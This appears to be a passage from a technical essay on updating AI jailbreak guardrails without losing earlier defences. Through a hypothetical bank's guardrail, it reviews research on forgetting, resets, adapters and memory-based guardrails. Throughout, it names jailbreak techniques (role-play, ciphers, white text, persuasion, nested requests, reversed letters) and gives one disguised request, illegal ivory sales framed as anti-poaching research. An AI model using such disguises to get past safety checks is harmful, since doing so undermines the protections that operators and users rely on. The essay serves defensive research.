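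AlphaStar also used resets, but on its attackers. These were specialists that looked for weaknesses in the main players (DeepMind, 2019). Each time the league saved a copy of a specialist, it reset that specialist to a starting version trained on human games. The reset encouraged the specialist to find a different weakness, while the saved copy let the main players keep practising against the old attack. The main players were never reset, so the experiment doesn't show whether an archive could restore a defender that had lost everything it learned.

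The approach also took a great deal of computing power. The league trained 12 players at once for 44 days, each on 32 specialised processors, and produced almost 900 saved players. The researchers note that their matches against humans didn't measure how well AlphaStar would resist opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for flaws, which is the situation most security systems face.

### Preparing for attackers with new abilities

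An archive of past attackers doesn't help against abilities that no attacker has used yet. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) dealt with this by training a new attacker themselves. They used a simulated company network in which the attacker tries to disrupt a critical server, and the defender can inspect computers, set up decoys, remove malicious files and restore machines.

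The baseline defender completely stopped two standard attackers. The researchers then gave an attacker two new abilities. It could flood machines with traffic to distract the defender, and it could break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. Nobody knew the best way to use these abilities, so the attacker learned by trial and error against a frozen defender, with rewards for each stage of a successful attack. The researchers then retrained the defender from its baseline weights against the new attacker and the two old ones.

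| Share of time the attacker disrupted the server | Baseline defender | Retrained defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New attacker, flooding only | 43% | 0% |
| New attacker, stealth only | 71% | 8% |
| New attacker, both abilities | 63% | 0% |
| Either old attacker | 0% | 0% |

Retraining made the defender slightly worse against the old attackers. In the version with both abilities, its average score fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against one old attacker and from −16.8 to −18.8 against the other. For comparison, the baseline scored −894.1 against the new attacker.

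Of these studies, this one comes closest to rebuilding an acting defender from an approved copy, and the result is encouraging. But Potteiger and colleagues didn't retrain a defender without the old attackers, so it isn't clear how much the archive contributed. They also tested the retrained defender against the same attacker it had practised on, and a new attacker trained to beat that defender might do much better. Someone also had to design the stages of the attack by hand, which requires a good idea of how the new abilities might be useful.

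### What an archive can't bring back

If the bank's archive is ready, rebuilding costs little compared with relearning from live attacks. The bank estimated that a month with the January guardrail would cost $51,750, or about $1,725 a day. If it has to withdraw the June guardrail immediately and run the January copy during six hours of retraining, the time Sangfor takes, it loses about $430. It loses nothing if it can safely leave the June guardrail running until the replacement is ready. The rebuilt guardrail may also be slightly worse than the old one. Catching 93% of white-text attacks instead of 95% would cost the bank another $1,200 a month.

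These figures assume that the bank has already collected and labelled the examples. Sangfor needs about ten hours per threat to do that. Its system handles only single requests or exchanges and couldn't yet produce training data for split requests, so the bank would have to produce those examples another way.

The most serious gap is knowledge that nobody labelled. The June guardrail may block some attacks that the bank's staff have never noticed, because it learned a general pattern from other cases. Those attacks aren't in the archive, so a rebuilt guardrail may miss them. Sangfor's search for unusual messages also misses some attacks. It ignores groups with fewer than 30 members, so it would never find a criminal who sends five carefully targeted messages.

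The bank can recover some of this knowledge before it retires the June guardrail. It can run the June and rebuilt versions on the same recent traffic and have someone review every message that only the June version blocks. Some of these will be harmless messages blocked by mistake. The rest are attacks missing from the archive, which the bank can add before training again. If privacy rules prevent it from storing the traffic, it can run both versions on live messages for a week before the reset. Neither comparison can show what the June version knows about attacks that don't occur during it, so the bank should also keep a sealed copy of that version, out of service, and test it on any unfamiliar attack that gets through.

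## Updating weights without overwriting earlier defences

A guardrail rebuilt from an archive lacks whatever nobody labelled. The bank could avoid that loss by keeping the June guardrail in service and training it further, with limits on how its weights may change. But limits that keep the weights close to their June values would preserve the guardrail's laxness along with its knowledge of white text. The bank could instead keep them close to their January values, which would preserve the approved behaviour but not what the guardrail learned in the spring.

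### Penalising changes to important weights

The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network moves from an old task to a new one, training minimises

(error on the new task) + Σ (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it. The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues take *F*ᵢ from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of the old error, so it is large when a small change in the weight makes that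 error rise steeply.

The toy guardrail with two weights shows why this helps. It gives the March attack a score of *w* and a harmless log a score of *w* + *v*, and it blocks anything above zero. After the March training, *w* = 1 and *v* = 0. The March error, (*w* − 1)², has a second derivative of 2 for *w* and 0 for *v*, because the March attacks never involved *v*. With λ = 1, the April training on logs therefore minimises

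(*w* + *v* + 1)² + (*w* − 1)².

Both terms are zero at *w* = 1 and *v* = −2, so the guardrail blocks the attack and passes the logs without replaying any March examples.

Equally stiff springs on both weights would do worse. Training would then minimise (*w* + *v* + 1)² + λ(*w* − 1)² + λ*v*², which has its minimum at *w* = λ/(λ + 2) and *v* = −2/(λ + 2). With λ = 1, the attack scores 1/3 and the log scores −1/3, so both verdicts are right, but only narrowly. With λ = 4, the log scores 1/3 and the guardrail wrongly blocks it.

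Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on several versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Equal penalties protected the first version but left the network unable to learn the next one properly, while their method let it remember the first and learn the next. They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, it never learned to play more than one game at a time. With their method, it learned several, though it scored below ten separately trained programs. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

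The method's weak point is its estimate of which weights are important. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took a program trained on one game and randomly changed its weights only in directions that, by their estimate, should have made no difference. The score fell as much as it did when they spread changes across the weights in the way the penalty allows. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

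In the toy guardrail, this could happen with an attack hidden inside a log file. Before April, such a file scores *w* + *v* = 1 and the guardrail blocks it. But the March examples included no such file, so the spring on *v* has no stiffness, and after April the file scores −1 and gets through. The bank would lose a defence it didn't know it had, which is the loss it hoped to avoid by not rebuilding.

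Elastic weight consolidation has also performed poorly in malware detection. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments on 100 Windows malware families, it averaged 25.6% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for training with no protection against forgetting. On 100 Android families, it averaged 17.1%, below the 26.5% for unprotected training.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

A stricter approach changes the weights only in directions that leave the old outputs unchanged. In the toy guardrail, the March attack uses only *w*, so its inputs are (1, 0), while a log's inputs are (1, 1). Training on logs pushes the weights in the direction (−1, −1). The engineer removes the part of that push along (1, 0), which leaves (0, −1). Training then lowers only *v*, until it reaches −2, and the attack's score stays the same.

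Each independent old case rules out another direction for changing the weights, so a network with enough old cases to protect would have little room to learn. The method also protects only the cases in the engineer's sample. The random-change experiment is another reason for caution, because the directions it tested were supposed to be safe but apparently were not. However, its estimate treated each weight separately, and a fuller estimate might find directions that are safe.

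### Blending old and new weights

FreeMOCA, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, lets the network learn freely and corrects the result afterwards. It keeps the weights from before the update and blends them with the new ones, layer by layer:

blended layer = (1 − λ) × old layer + λ × new layer.

The layers that changed most get the smallest λ, so they keep more of their old values. After its unprotected April training, the toy guardrail had *w* = 0 and *v* = −1 and no longer detected the attack. Blending these weights with the March weights at λ = 0.6 gives *w* = 0.4 and *v* = −0.6. The attack then scores 0.4 and the log scores −0.2, so the guardrail classifies both correctly. At λ = 0.4, it would wrongly block the log.

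FreeMOCA stores one copy of the previous weights instead of old malware samples. It showed no forgetting on Android malware, but its accuracy averaged 66.1% across the updates, compared with 86.1% for retraining on everything. Its low forgetting on Windows malware also came with poor accuracy.

The gap is much smaller when the detector only has to decide whether a file is malicious. Over 12 monthly updates on Windows files, FreeMOCA averaged 93.0%, compared with 92.1% for unprotected training, 90.9% for elastic weight consolidation and 96.5% for full retraining. Blending therefore seems to help a guardrail that gives yes-or-no verdicts only a little, with about a fifth of the gain from full retraining.

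The bank could also blend the January weights with the June ones as a soft reset. This would weaken both the laxness and the threat knowledge, since the formula does not distinguish between them. It is also riskier than ordinary blending. Asadi and colleagues expect their method to work between one update and the next, and warn that it may deteriorate when the task has changed a lot or errors build up over many blends.

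### Adapters and the AdaptiveGuard experiments

Suppose one layer of the guardrail is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. A low-rank adapter of rank 32 consists of two narrow grids, 1,000 by 32 and 32 by 1,000, and adds their product to the layer. The adapter has 64,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in the full layer.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested adapters on a guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label messages as safe or unsafe, and had it update itself whenever a message looked unfamiliar. The system represents each message as a list of numbers from inside the network, then measures how far that list is from the average safe message and the average unsafe one in the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference more weight when messages normally vary less in that respect. The best-performing setting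 flags a message as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearer average is greater than that of 99% of the training messages.

This trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds, including role-play prompts, ciphers and translations into Zulu. Of the messages it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, but that share would be lower in practice, where attacks are rare. Judging by these figures, it also flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test. At that rate, the bank's 100,000 harmless messages a month would set off about 3,500 updates, compared with about 320 from real attacks. The experiments trained the guardrail only on confirmed jailbreaks. If the bank treated every unfamiliar message as an attack, its guardrail would learn mostly from mislabelled customer messages, so someone would have to check the labels first.

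The trigger also misses attacks that look ordinary, like the misinformation in Sangfor's tests.

Once updating began, the guardrail usually reached its best detection rate on a new attack after two updates, each on a single message. In the main tests, though, Yang and colleagues restarted the guardrail from the same copy for each attack. They also trained one guardrail on all ten attacks in sequence. It caught 100% of held-out examples of every attack, or 98% on average if training on each attack stopped once detection reached 95%. Because they scored each attack after the guardrail had trained on that attack, not after all ten, the results show that it could keep learning but provide little evidence for their conclusion that it remembered earlier attacks.

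The retention test used the ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. After learning a new attack through an adapter, the guardrail had a median F1 score of 85% on these prompts, compared with 80% after full fine-tuning. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the cases to catch, a guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would also score about 80%, so full fine-tuning on only jailbreaks may have taught the guardrail to block nearly everything. The adapter did better, but the test didn't include harmless messages in unusual formats, such as the encoded text that Akhi's classifier misclassified.

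### Changes in outputs predict forgetting better than changes in weights

Penalties, blending and adapters all limit how the weights change, but the amount of change may be the wrong thing to measure. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training language models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers it produces itself. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly intact, but supervised fine-tuning damaged them considerably.

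The best predictor of the damage was how far the model's outputs on the new task had shifted from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the shift by the KL divergence, which for one message is

Σ *p*₀ × ln(*p*₀ / *p*),

where *p*₀ and *p* are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a guardrail can answer "safe", "blocked" or "unsafe", and both of the last two stop the message. These figures for one attack are invented:

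| | "Safe" | "Blocked" | "Unsafe" | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| After reinforcement learning | 4% | 72% | 24% | 1.27 |
| After imitating a teacher who writes "unsafe" | 4% | 1% | 95% | 2.42 |

Both trained versions missed the attack at the same low rate. Reinforcement learning made the correct answers more likely while keeping their original proportions. Imitation also changed the wording, which nearly doubled the shift.

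The shift in a model's outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. In the small network, the size of the weight change explained at most 58%, even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted each change by its importance, as elastic weight consolidation does. An operator can measure the shift without any old data by running the old and new versions on the new attacks and comparing their outputs. A large shift is only a general warning of forgetting and doesn't show which old defence has weakened.

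Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved that imitation can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. In their simplified classifier, training on a new task strengthens the teacher's preferred wording for inputs typical of that task. This can raise a wrong answer's score above the right answer's, including on old inputs. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the reward is the same for any correct wording. The proof assumes the reward is always accurate, which the bank's hurried staff could not guarantee.

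Reinforcement learning does not always have the advantage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning forgets less when the teacher and student are similar models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning disrupted fewer of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. Slow learning is a problem for a defender because attacks get through in the meantime.

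*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from training too aggressively. One test used a lower learning rate, which makes each weight change smaller, and fewer examples per step. The model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. In another test, gentler supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

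Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings, so the two results are not easy to reconcile. Still, a lower learning rate is easy to test, and the bank should try it before anything more elaborate. The choice between the two kinds of training may also matter less for a guardrail that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", since each input has only one correct answer.

### Training a guardrail against an evolving attacker

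*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a guardrail can learn from many rounds of new attacks without limits on how its weights change, if the training data are well chosen. The team started from Qwen3Guard, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters, and trained all of its weights for 20 rounds, each continuing from the last. The attacker was a program with a written list of methods for disguising a request. The list grew from 50 methods to 200 as the program found new ones online, combined old ones and revised those that failed.

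In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests and tries up to 20 times per request to make the current guardrail misjudge it. Another model checks that the disguise hasn't changed what the request asks for. The guardrail then trains on 500 examples, half disguised and half plain originals, and only 10% of them harmful. Each disguised request keeps the label of its original, so if the guardrail becomes too permissive, its mistakes can't carry over into the next round.

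The final guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. A version trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts from the final attacker reached 89.6%. The final guardrail was also better at resisting kinds of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training, which fooled it 26% of the time, compared with 54% for an early version.

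Training on harmless examples kept the guardrail from blocking many more harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the final guardrail let 80% through. This fell to 59% when Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless examples, and to 25% when they removed them altogether.

Later versions of the guardrail also resisted earlier versions of the attacker better than before, an encouraging sign that updates did not erase earlier defences. But the attacker never discards a useful disguise, so the guardrail may keep practising against old ones. Its retention probably depends heavily on this built-in replay, and the experiment can't show how long a defence would last without practice. The written list is useful to an operator planning resets because it sits outside the guardrail, so the bank could restore the January weights and run the attacker against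 them again.

### Can values and threat knowledge be separated?

Building a value core inside the weights would be hard because values and threat knowledge probably share weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that similar tasks shared weights throughout the network, while very different tasks used separate weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. The bank's guardrail uses its threat knowledge to make one decision, to block or to pass, and laxness affects that same decision. Threat knowledge and laxness therefore probably share weights near the output, though Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied a small digit-recognition network.

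Training that has nothing to do with safety can also affect a model's values. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can compromise a language model's safety even when users don't intend it to. Safety also declined in the self-training runs by Shao and colleagues, with no attacker involved. An update that teaches the guardrail about white text could therefore make it laxer, even if every label is correct.

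Freezing the original weights doesn't solve this, because an adapter trained on lax verdicts makes the whole guardrail lax.

A more promising approach is to separate values from threat knowledge in the data instead of the weights. The bank could keep a fixed set of cases that define the guardrail's limits, with the verdicts it approved in January, and mix them into every update. DARWIN's plain originals serve a similar purpose. The bank could also penalise changes to the guardrail's outputs on those cases. Unlike the penalty on negative flips, this one would compare outputs with those of the January guardrail and exclude the spring's attacks.

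The bank could then choose among several training runs using a rule that Joshi and colleagues propose. The rule picks the run with the largest gain on the new task among those that lose no more than a set amount of earlier performance. Their measure of earlier performance averages nine categories, two of which are refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. This average can hide a large loss in one category, because a 9-point fall in refusals could lower it by only 1 point. The bank should therefore set a separate limit for each category it cares about.

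### What each kind of removal costs

Adapters give the bank more choice about what to reset. Suppose it had trained four of them on the January guardrail during the spring: one for each of the three new attacks and one for staff feedback. The feedback adapter contains the laxness, along with some useful lessons about odd but harmless messages. If the adapters don't interfere with one another, the bank's earlier estimates give these costs for the month after a removal:

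| What the bank resets | What it loses | What it fixes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-text adapter | Detection of white text | Nothing, unless that adapter is faulty | $51,000 |
| Feedback adapter | Lessons about harmless messages | Laxness towards older jailbreaks | −$18,500 |
| All four adapters | Everything learned since January | All drift in the adapters | $51,750 |
| The whole model | Everything learned since January | All drift, plus any tampering with the original weights | $51,750 |

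Removing only the feedback adapter would save the bank money, because it would fix the laxness and keep the defences against all three new attacks. In practice, the fix would probably be incomplete, because lessons from staff feedback could also end up in the attack adapters if the same people labelled the attacks.

Interference is likely if the bank trains each adapter on top of the last. Suppose the toy guardrail starts with both weights at zero. A March adapter adds 1 to *w*, and an April adapter, trained on top of it with logs alone, subtracts 1 from both weights, so the guardrail misses the attack. Removing the April adapter restores the March defence, but removing the March adapter instead leaves *w* at −1, a value that neither round of training produced. The bank can prevent this by training every adapter separately on the January weights. But then the adapters haven't been trained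 together, so the bank has to test them together before using them and again after removing one.

Restoring the whole model makes sense if the bank suspects that someone has altered the original weights or merged an adapter into them. Otherwise, it deletes the same knowledge that removing all the adapters would. The bank can check for either change by comparing the original weights with the sealed copy, which takes far less effort than relearning a season's attacks.

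A bank that trains all the weights, as Qi and colleagues did, has no adapters to remove, but it can save a copy after each update and go back to the latest one that passes its tests. If the laxness became unacceptable only in May, restoring the April copy would keep everything the guardrail had learned by April. That copy may already be slightly lax, so the bank should judge it against the limits approved in January rather than against the June version.

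## Keeping threat knowledge outside the model

The bank can delete an adapter, but it can't read one to find out what the guardrail learned. It could instead leave the January weights unchanged and have the guardrail record each lesson as an entry in an external memory. The guardrail would look up the relevant entries whenever a message arrived. A reset would restore the weights, the prompt and the control code but keep the entry about white text.

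Threat knowledge stored outside the model can survive a reset, but the restored guardrail still has to find the right entry and apply it without blocking harmless messages that resemble the attack. It also has to keep doing so as new entries are added.

### How Membrane records an attack

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, describe a guardrail that works this way. Some of them work at KakaoBank, a South Korean bank. Membrane runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and never retrains it. Its memory holds up to 200 entries in plain language, each with two or three parts:

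- **The attack.** This part names the strategy, the action requested and the intended harm. The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight, such as persuasion or role-play, plus "other".
- **The decision criteria.** One half lists the conditions for blocking a request. The other half describes similar-looking requests that the guardrail should let through.
- **The tool context.** Entries for agents also describe what the agent would do and when the same action is safe.

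Filing entries by strategy lets one entry cover many topics, since an attacker can use a fake research project as an excuse to ask about smuggling or weapons. When Choi and colleagues built the memory from a single jailbreak method, it kept 87% of its score against other methods in the chatbot tests.

The harmless half is there because a guardrail that reads only about attacks tends to block anything that looks like one. Choi and colleagues measured this by adding one part of the system at a time. The figures are averages over plain harmful requests and six jailbreak methods:

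| Version | Chatbot: attacks let through | Chatbot: harmless requests refused | Agent: attacks let through | Agent: harmless tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past messages stored with their verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured entries, attack side only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Space for a harmless side, but no harmless examples | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
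| A harmless example for every attack | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Filter for irrelevant entries | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Structured entries stopped far more attacks than stored messages did, but false refusals rose sharply. Pairing each attack with a harmless request brought false refusals back down with little loss of protection.

### One attack from start to finish

An example from the paper starts with a request for places to sell elephant ivory illegally. A jailbreak program disguises it as research that will help stop poaching. Its harmless counterpart asks where to photograph elephants legally. Membrane handles the pair in four steps:

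1. The guard, which is the part that makes the final decision, judges the messages. It accepts the research story and lets the ivory request through, so the system records a successful jailbreak.
2. A planner, which is the same language model with different instructions, compares the attack with existing entries. It can create an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. No entry covers this attack, so it creates one.
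3. A writer drafts the entry. The strategy is persuasion, and the condition for blocking is a research story combined with a request for practical details of a crime. The harmless side describes looking for places to photograph elephants legally.
4. Ordinary code checks the format, rejects near-duplicates and saves the entry.

Suppose someone later poses as a researcher and asks how smugglers sell rhino horn. Membrane converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for the stored entries, and fetches the 15 closest entries. The language model then labels each one as applying, possibly applying or not applying. Membrane normally drops the entries that don't apply and passes up to five of the others to the guard, which reads them alongside the message and the operator's policy. The ivory entry should lead the guard to block the request, while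 a tourist's question about elephant parks should match the harmless side.

The harmless side of the saved entry repeats the photography request almost word for word, so it gives no guidance on handling a real conservation researcher. A human reviewer could easily spot this weakness. It would be better to add that case to the bank before relying on the entry.

The policy and the guard's instructions stay fixed while the entries change, which is fairly close to a value core with updatable threat knowledge. But the separation is incomplete, because the guard must pass any request that clearly matches an entry's rule for safe actions, even if the request otherwise looks like an attack. An overly generous rule would make the guardrail lax, and restoring the weights wouldn't remove the rule.

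### What learning adds against a new attack

Choi and colleagues tested how Membrane handles an unfamiliar attack. They built its memory from five jailbreak methods, withheld the sixth, and then sent it a stream of requests, half using the withheld method and half harmless. One copy of Membrane kept its memory frozen and another could learn. The learning copy judged each request before learning from it and never saw the same request twice. A separate model reviewed its decisions without access to the correct answers.

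The table shows the results for agents. The second figure in each pair comes from the end of the stream:

| Withheld method | Attacks let through, frozen → learning | Harmless tasks refused, frozen → learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| Strategies saved from past successes (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |
| Repeated rewording (PAIR) | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
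| Reversed letters or words (FlipAttack) | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
| Requests nested in another task (ReNeLLM) | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| Branching search for a wording that works (TAP) | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |

Learning helped against every method but increased false refusals every time. On chatbots, it lowered the average share of attacks let through from 23.5% to 12.7%, and false refusals rose only from 3.4% to 4.5%. The agents in these tests described what they would do instead of doing it, so the results don't measure actual damage.

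The frozen figures give a rough estimate of the effect of a reset that wipes recent entries. Like a defender after such a reset, the frozen copy had its general skill and some older lessons but nothing about the new attack. By this comparison, wiping the recent entries on persuasion would raise the share of attacks let through by about 39 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen copy had never learned about the attack. Its memory also came from only eight harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts, so an established defender with more older entries might lose less.

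Learning may still cost the bank more than it saves if attacks are rare. If the bank's guardrail improved as much as Membrane did against persuasion, and the bank faced 30 such attacks a month at $2,000 each, it would save about $23,600 a month. But if false refusals rose by the same 11.9 points across its 100,000 harmless messages, they would cost $59,500. The real increase would probably be much smaller, because the test's harmless tasks were counterparts of harmful ones and most customers' messages are not. The bank should still measure the increase on its own traffic before letting the guardrail write entries freely.

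In the chatbot tests, Membrane's overall score rose by about 20 points with seven attacks and their harmless counterparts in memory, and by 32.6 points with 80. If the bank ever has to clear its memory, it could therefore recover much of the benefit by having people check a few entries and restoring those first.

The memory's value also depends on the model that reads it. When Choi and colleagues ran the same system on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, it let through fewer attacks on agents but refused 35% to 48% of harmless tasks, compared with 7% to 14% for the smaller model. Restoring the same January weights avoids this problem, but the bank should repeat its tests if it moves the memory to a different baseline.

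### Memory compared with fine-tuning

Choi and colleagues also trained adapters for the same guard model on the interactions that Membrane had used to build its memory. They compared the results with a score that combines *b*, the share of attacks blocked, and *h*, the share of harmless requests let through:

score = 2*bh* / (*b* + *h*).

They multiplied this by 100. On chatbots, with each method withheld in turn, the averages were:

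| Version | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membrane, frozen | 23.5% | 3.4% | 84.8 |
| Membrane, learning | 12.7% | 4.5% | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned guard | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |

Membrane's narrow lead comes from a comparison that favours it, because it could learn from the withheld attack while the fine-tuned guard stayed frozen. When neither could learn, the fine-tuned guard scored about four points higher. It also let through far fewer attacks, so an operator for whom one missed attack would be disastrous might prefer it despite its false refusals.

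The false refusals were much worse outside the original test. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are two public collections of harmless requests that sound harmful, and XSTest also includes some harmful ones. Choi and colleagues kept Membrane's memory frozen for both:

| Version | XSTest: harmless refused | OR-Bench-Hard: harmless refused | XSTest: harmful blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard without memory | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
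| Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuned guard, one method withheld | 52.5% | 94.1% | 99.3% |

Membrane's memory made the guard more accurate on harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Fine-tuning seems to have made the guard treat nearly everything as harmful. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can affect every decision, while a memory entry affects only the messages for which Membrane retrieves it.

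However, the training data may be part of the cause. The harmless requests read like ordinary questions, while the attacks were often heavily disguised, so the guard could have learned to treat disguise itself as harmful. In the DARWIN experiments, Qi and colleagues prevented many false refusals by disguising the harmless examples as well. A fine-tuned guard trained that way might compare much better with Membrane.

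Membrane is also slow, taking an average of 12.9 seconds to judge a chatbot message on the researchers' hardware. Removing the filter for irrelevant entries cut this to 2.3 seconds but lowered the overall score by 1.7 points, which is probably worthwhile for a bank with customers waiting.

### Other ways to write the entries

Choi and colleagues ran three other guardrails with memories through their main tests, in which Membrane's memory was frozen but covered all six jailbreak methods. RAD retrieves stored safety knowledge for each message but doesn't pair attacks with harmless requests. GuardAgent keeps a memory of individual interactions, and AGrail stores safety checks for the actions an agent might take. Averaged over the six methods, the results were:

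| Guardrail | Setting | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAD | Chatbot | 36.0% | 3.4% |
| Membrane | Chatbot | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| GuardAgent | Agent | 21.7% | 52.7% |
| AGrail | Agent | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| Membrane | Agent | 29.9% | 10.1% |

RAD refused slightly fewer harmless requests than Membrane, so a memory without harmless examples doesn't always cause over-refusal. But RAD also let through three times as many attacks. GuardAgent let through fewer attacks than Membrane, but it refused more than half of the harmless tasks.

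*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds up a list of safety checks as it runs. Before an agent acts, one copy of a language model retrieves the checks for similar actions and revises them. If the agent is about to move a file, for example, this copy might add a check for an existing file that the move would overwrite. A second copy carries out each check, using a tool if necessary, and deletes any that are redundant or wrong, or that block legitimate actions. The system saves the revised list for next time. General safety criteria limit what the checks can cover, and the operator can add rules for a particular task.

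In its developers' tests with a stronger model, AGrail stopped every prompt-injection attack on an agent that operated a computer and blocked only 4.4% of harmless actions. These results were far better than those in the Membrane study, but the attacks and tasks were different. The bank shouldn't assume that either set of figures would hold for its chatbot.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) uses shorter entries. After a successful attack, the system writes a rule of the form "if the request uses this disguise, refuse in this way" and files it under a label for the disguise. Under one rule, the model should refuse to give step-by-step instructions when a request wraps a harmful question in stories within stories. For each new message, the system identifies the disguise, retrieves at most two rules and decides how firmly to refuse.

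They started with an empty memory, so their results show how quickly such a system relearns after its memory is wiped. On one Gemini model, attack success fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 attacks. Judging by the success rates without a defence, only about one to six of those 20 would have got through. That is far fewer than the 50 misses assumed for the bank's guardrail, but each stream contained only one kind of attack. The system also has to detect that an attack has succeeded, which it does by having the same model score its own responses for harmfulness.

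Contrary to the paper's abstract, the rules increased false refusals. The system refused 3.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest with an empty memory and 9.6% after learning rules for four kinds of attack. Hu and Hooi blame the step that identifies disguises, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But such a mistake causes a false refusal only when the memory contains a rule to apply, so the growing memory was part of the cause.

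### Does an external memory avoid forgetting?

Adding an entry to an external memory leaves the older entries intact, which might prevent forgetting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* with a frozen Gemini model that worked through groups of tasks in sequence. They used four streams of tasks. In one, only the database the agent queried changed. In another, the tools stayed the same but the right way to use them changed. The third moved between science experiments, tool use and database queries, and the fourth combined all these kinds of change.

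The agent learned in one of three ways. ReasoningBank adds an entry after each task and retrieves the most similar entry for the next. GEPA rewrites a shared section of the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code.

For each group of tasks, Chen and colleagues defined

plasticity = (accuracy just after learning the group) − (accuracy at the start),

stability = −(interference + forgetting).

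Interference is the average drop below the starting accuracy on a group of tasks while the agent is learning earlier groups. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy between the end of the group's training and the end of the stream. Perfect stability is zero. For example, on one group of tool tasks, ReasoningBank's accuracy started at 53.8%, rose to 66.3% after it learned the group, and fell to 58.3% after it learned another. Its plasticity was 12.5 points, its forgetting 8 points and its stability −8.

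The table shows plasticity followed by stability, in percentage points:

| What changes | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 0.7 / −1.1 | 1.7 / −4.8 | −2.0 / −0.3 |
| Correct use of the same tools | 8.5 / −4.8 | 11.0 / −6.5 | 3.8 / −0.5 |
| Type of task | 1.1 / −0.4 | 4.7 / −2.4 | 4.2 / −3.1 |
| All of these | 3.1 / −1.4 | 7.5 / −3.3 | 2.9 / −4.4 |
| **Average** | **3.3 / −1.9** | **6.2 / −4.3** | **2.2 / −2.1** |

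On average, all three methods left the agent better off at the end, by 3.7 points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. GEPA learned the most in every stream but also lost the most on average. Meta-Harness looks stable in the first two streams mainly because it tested its edits and rejected at least half of them. Without that test, its stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5.

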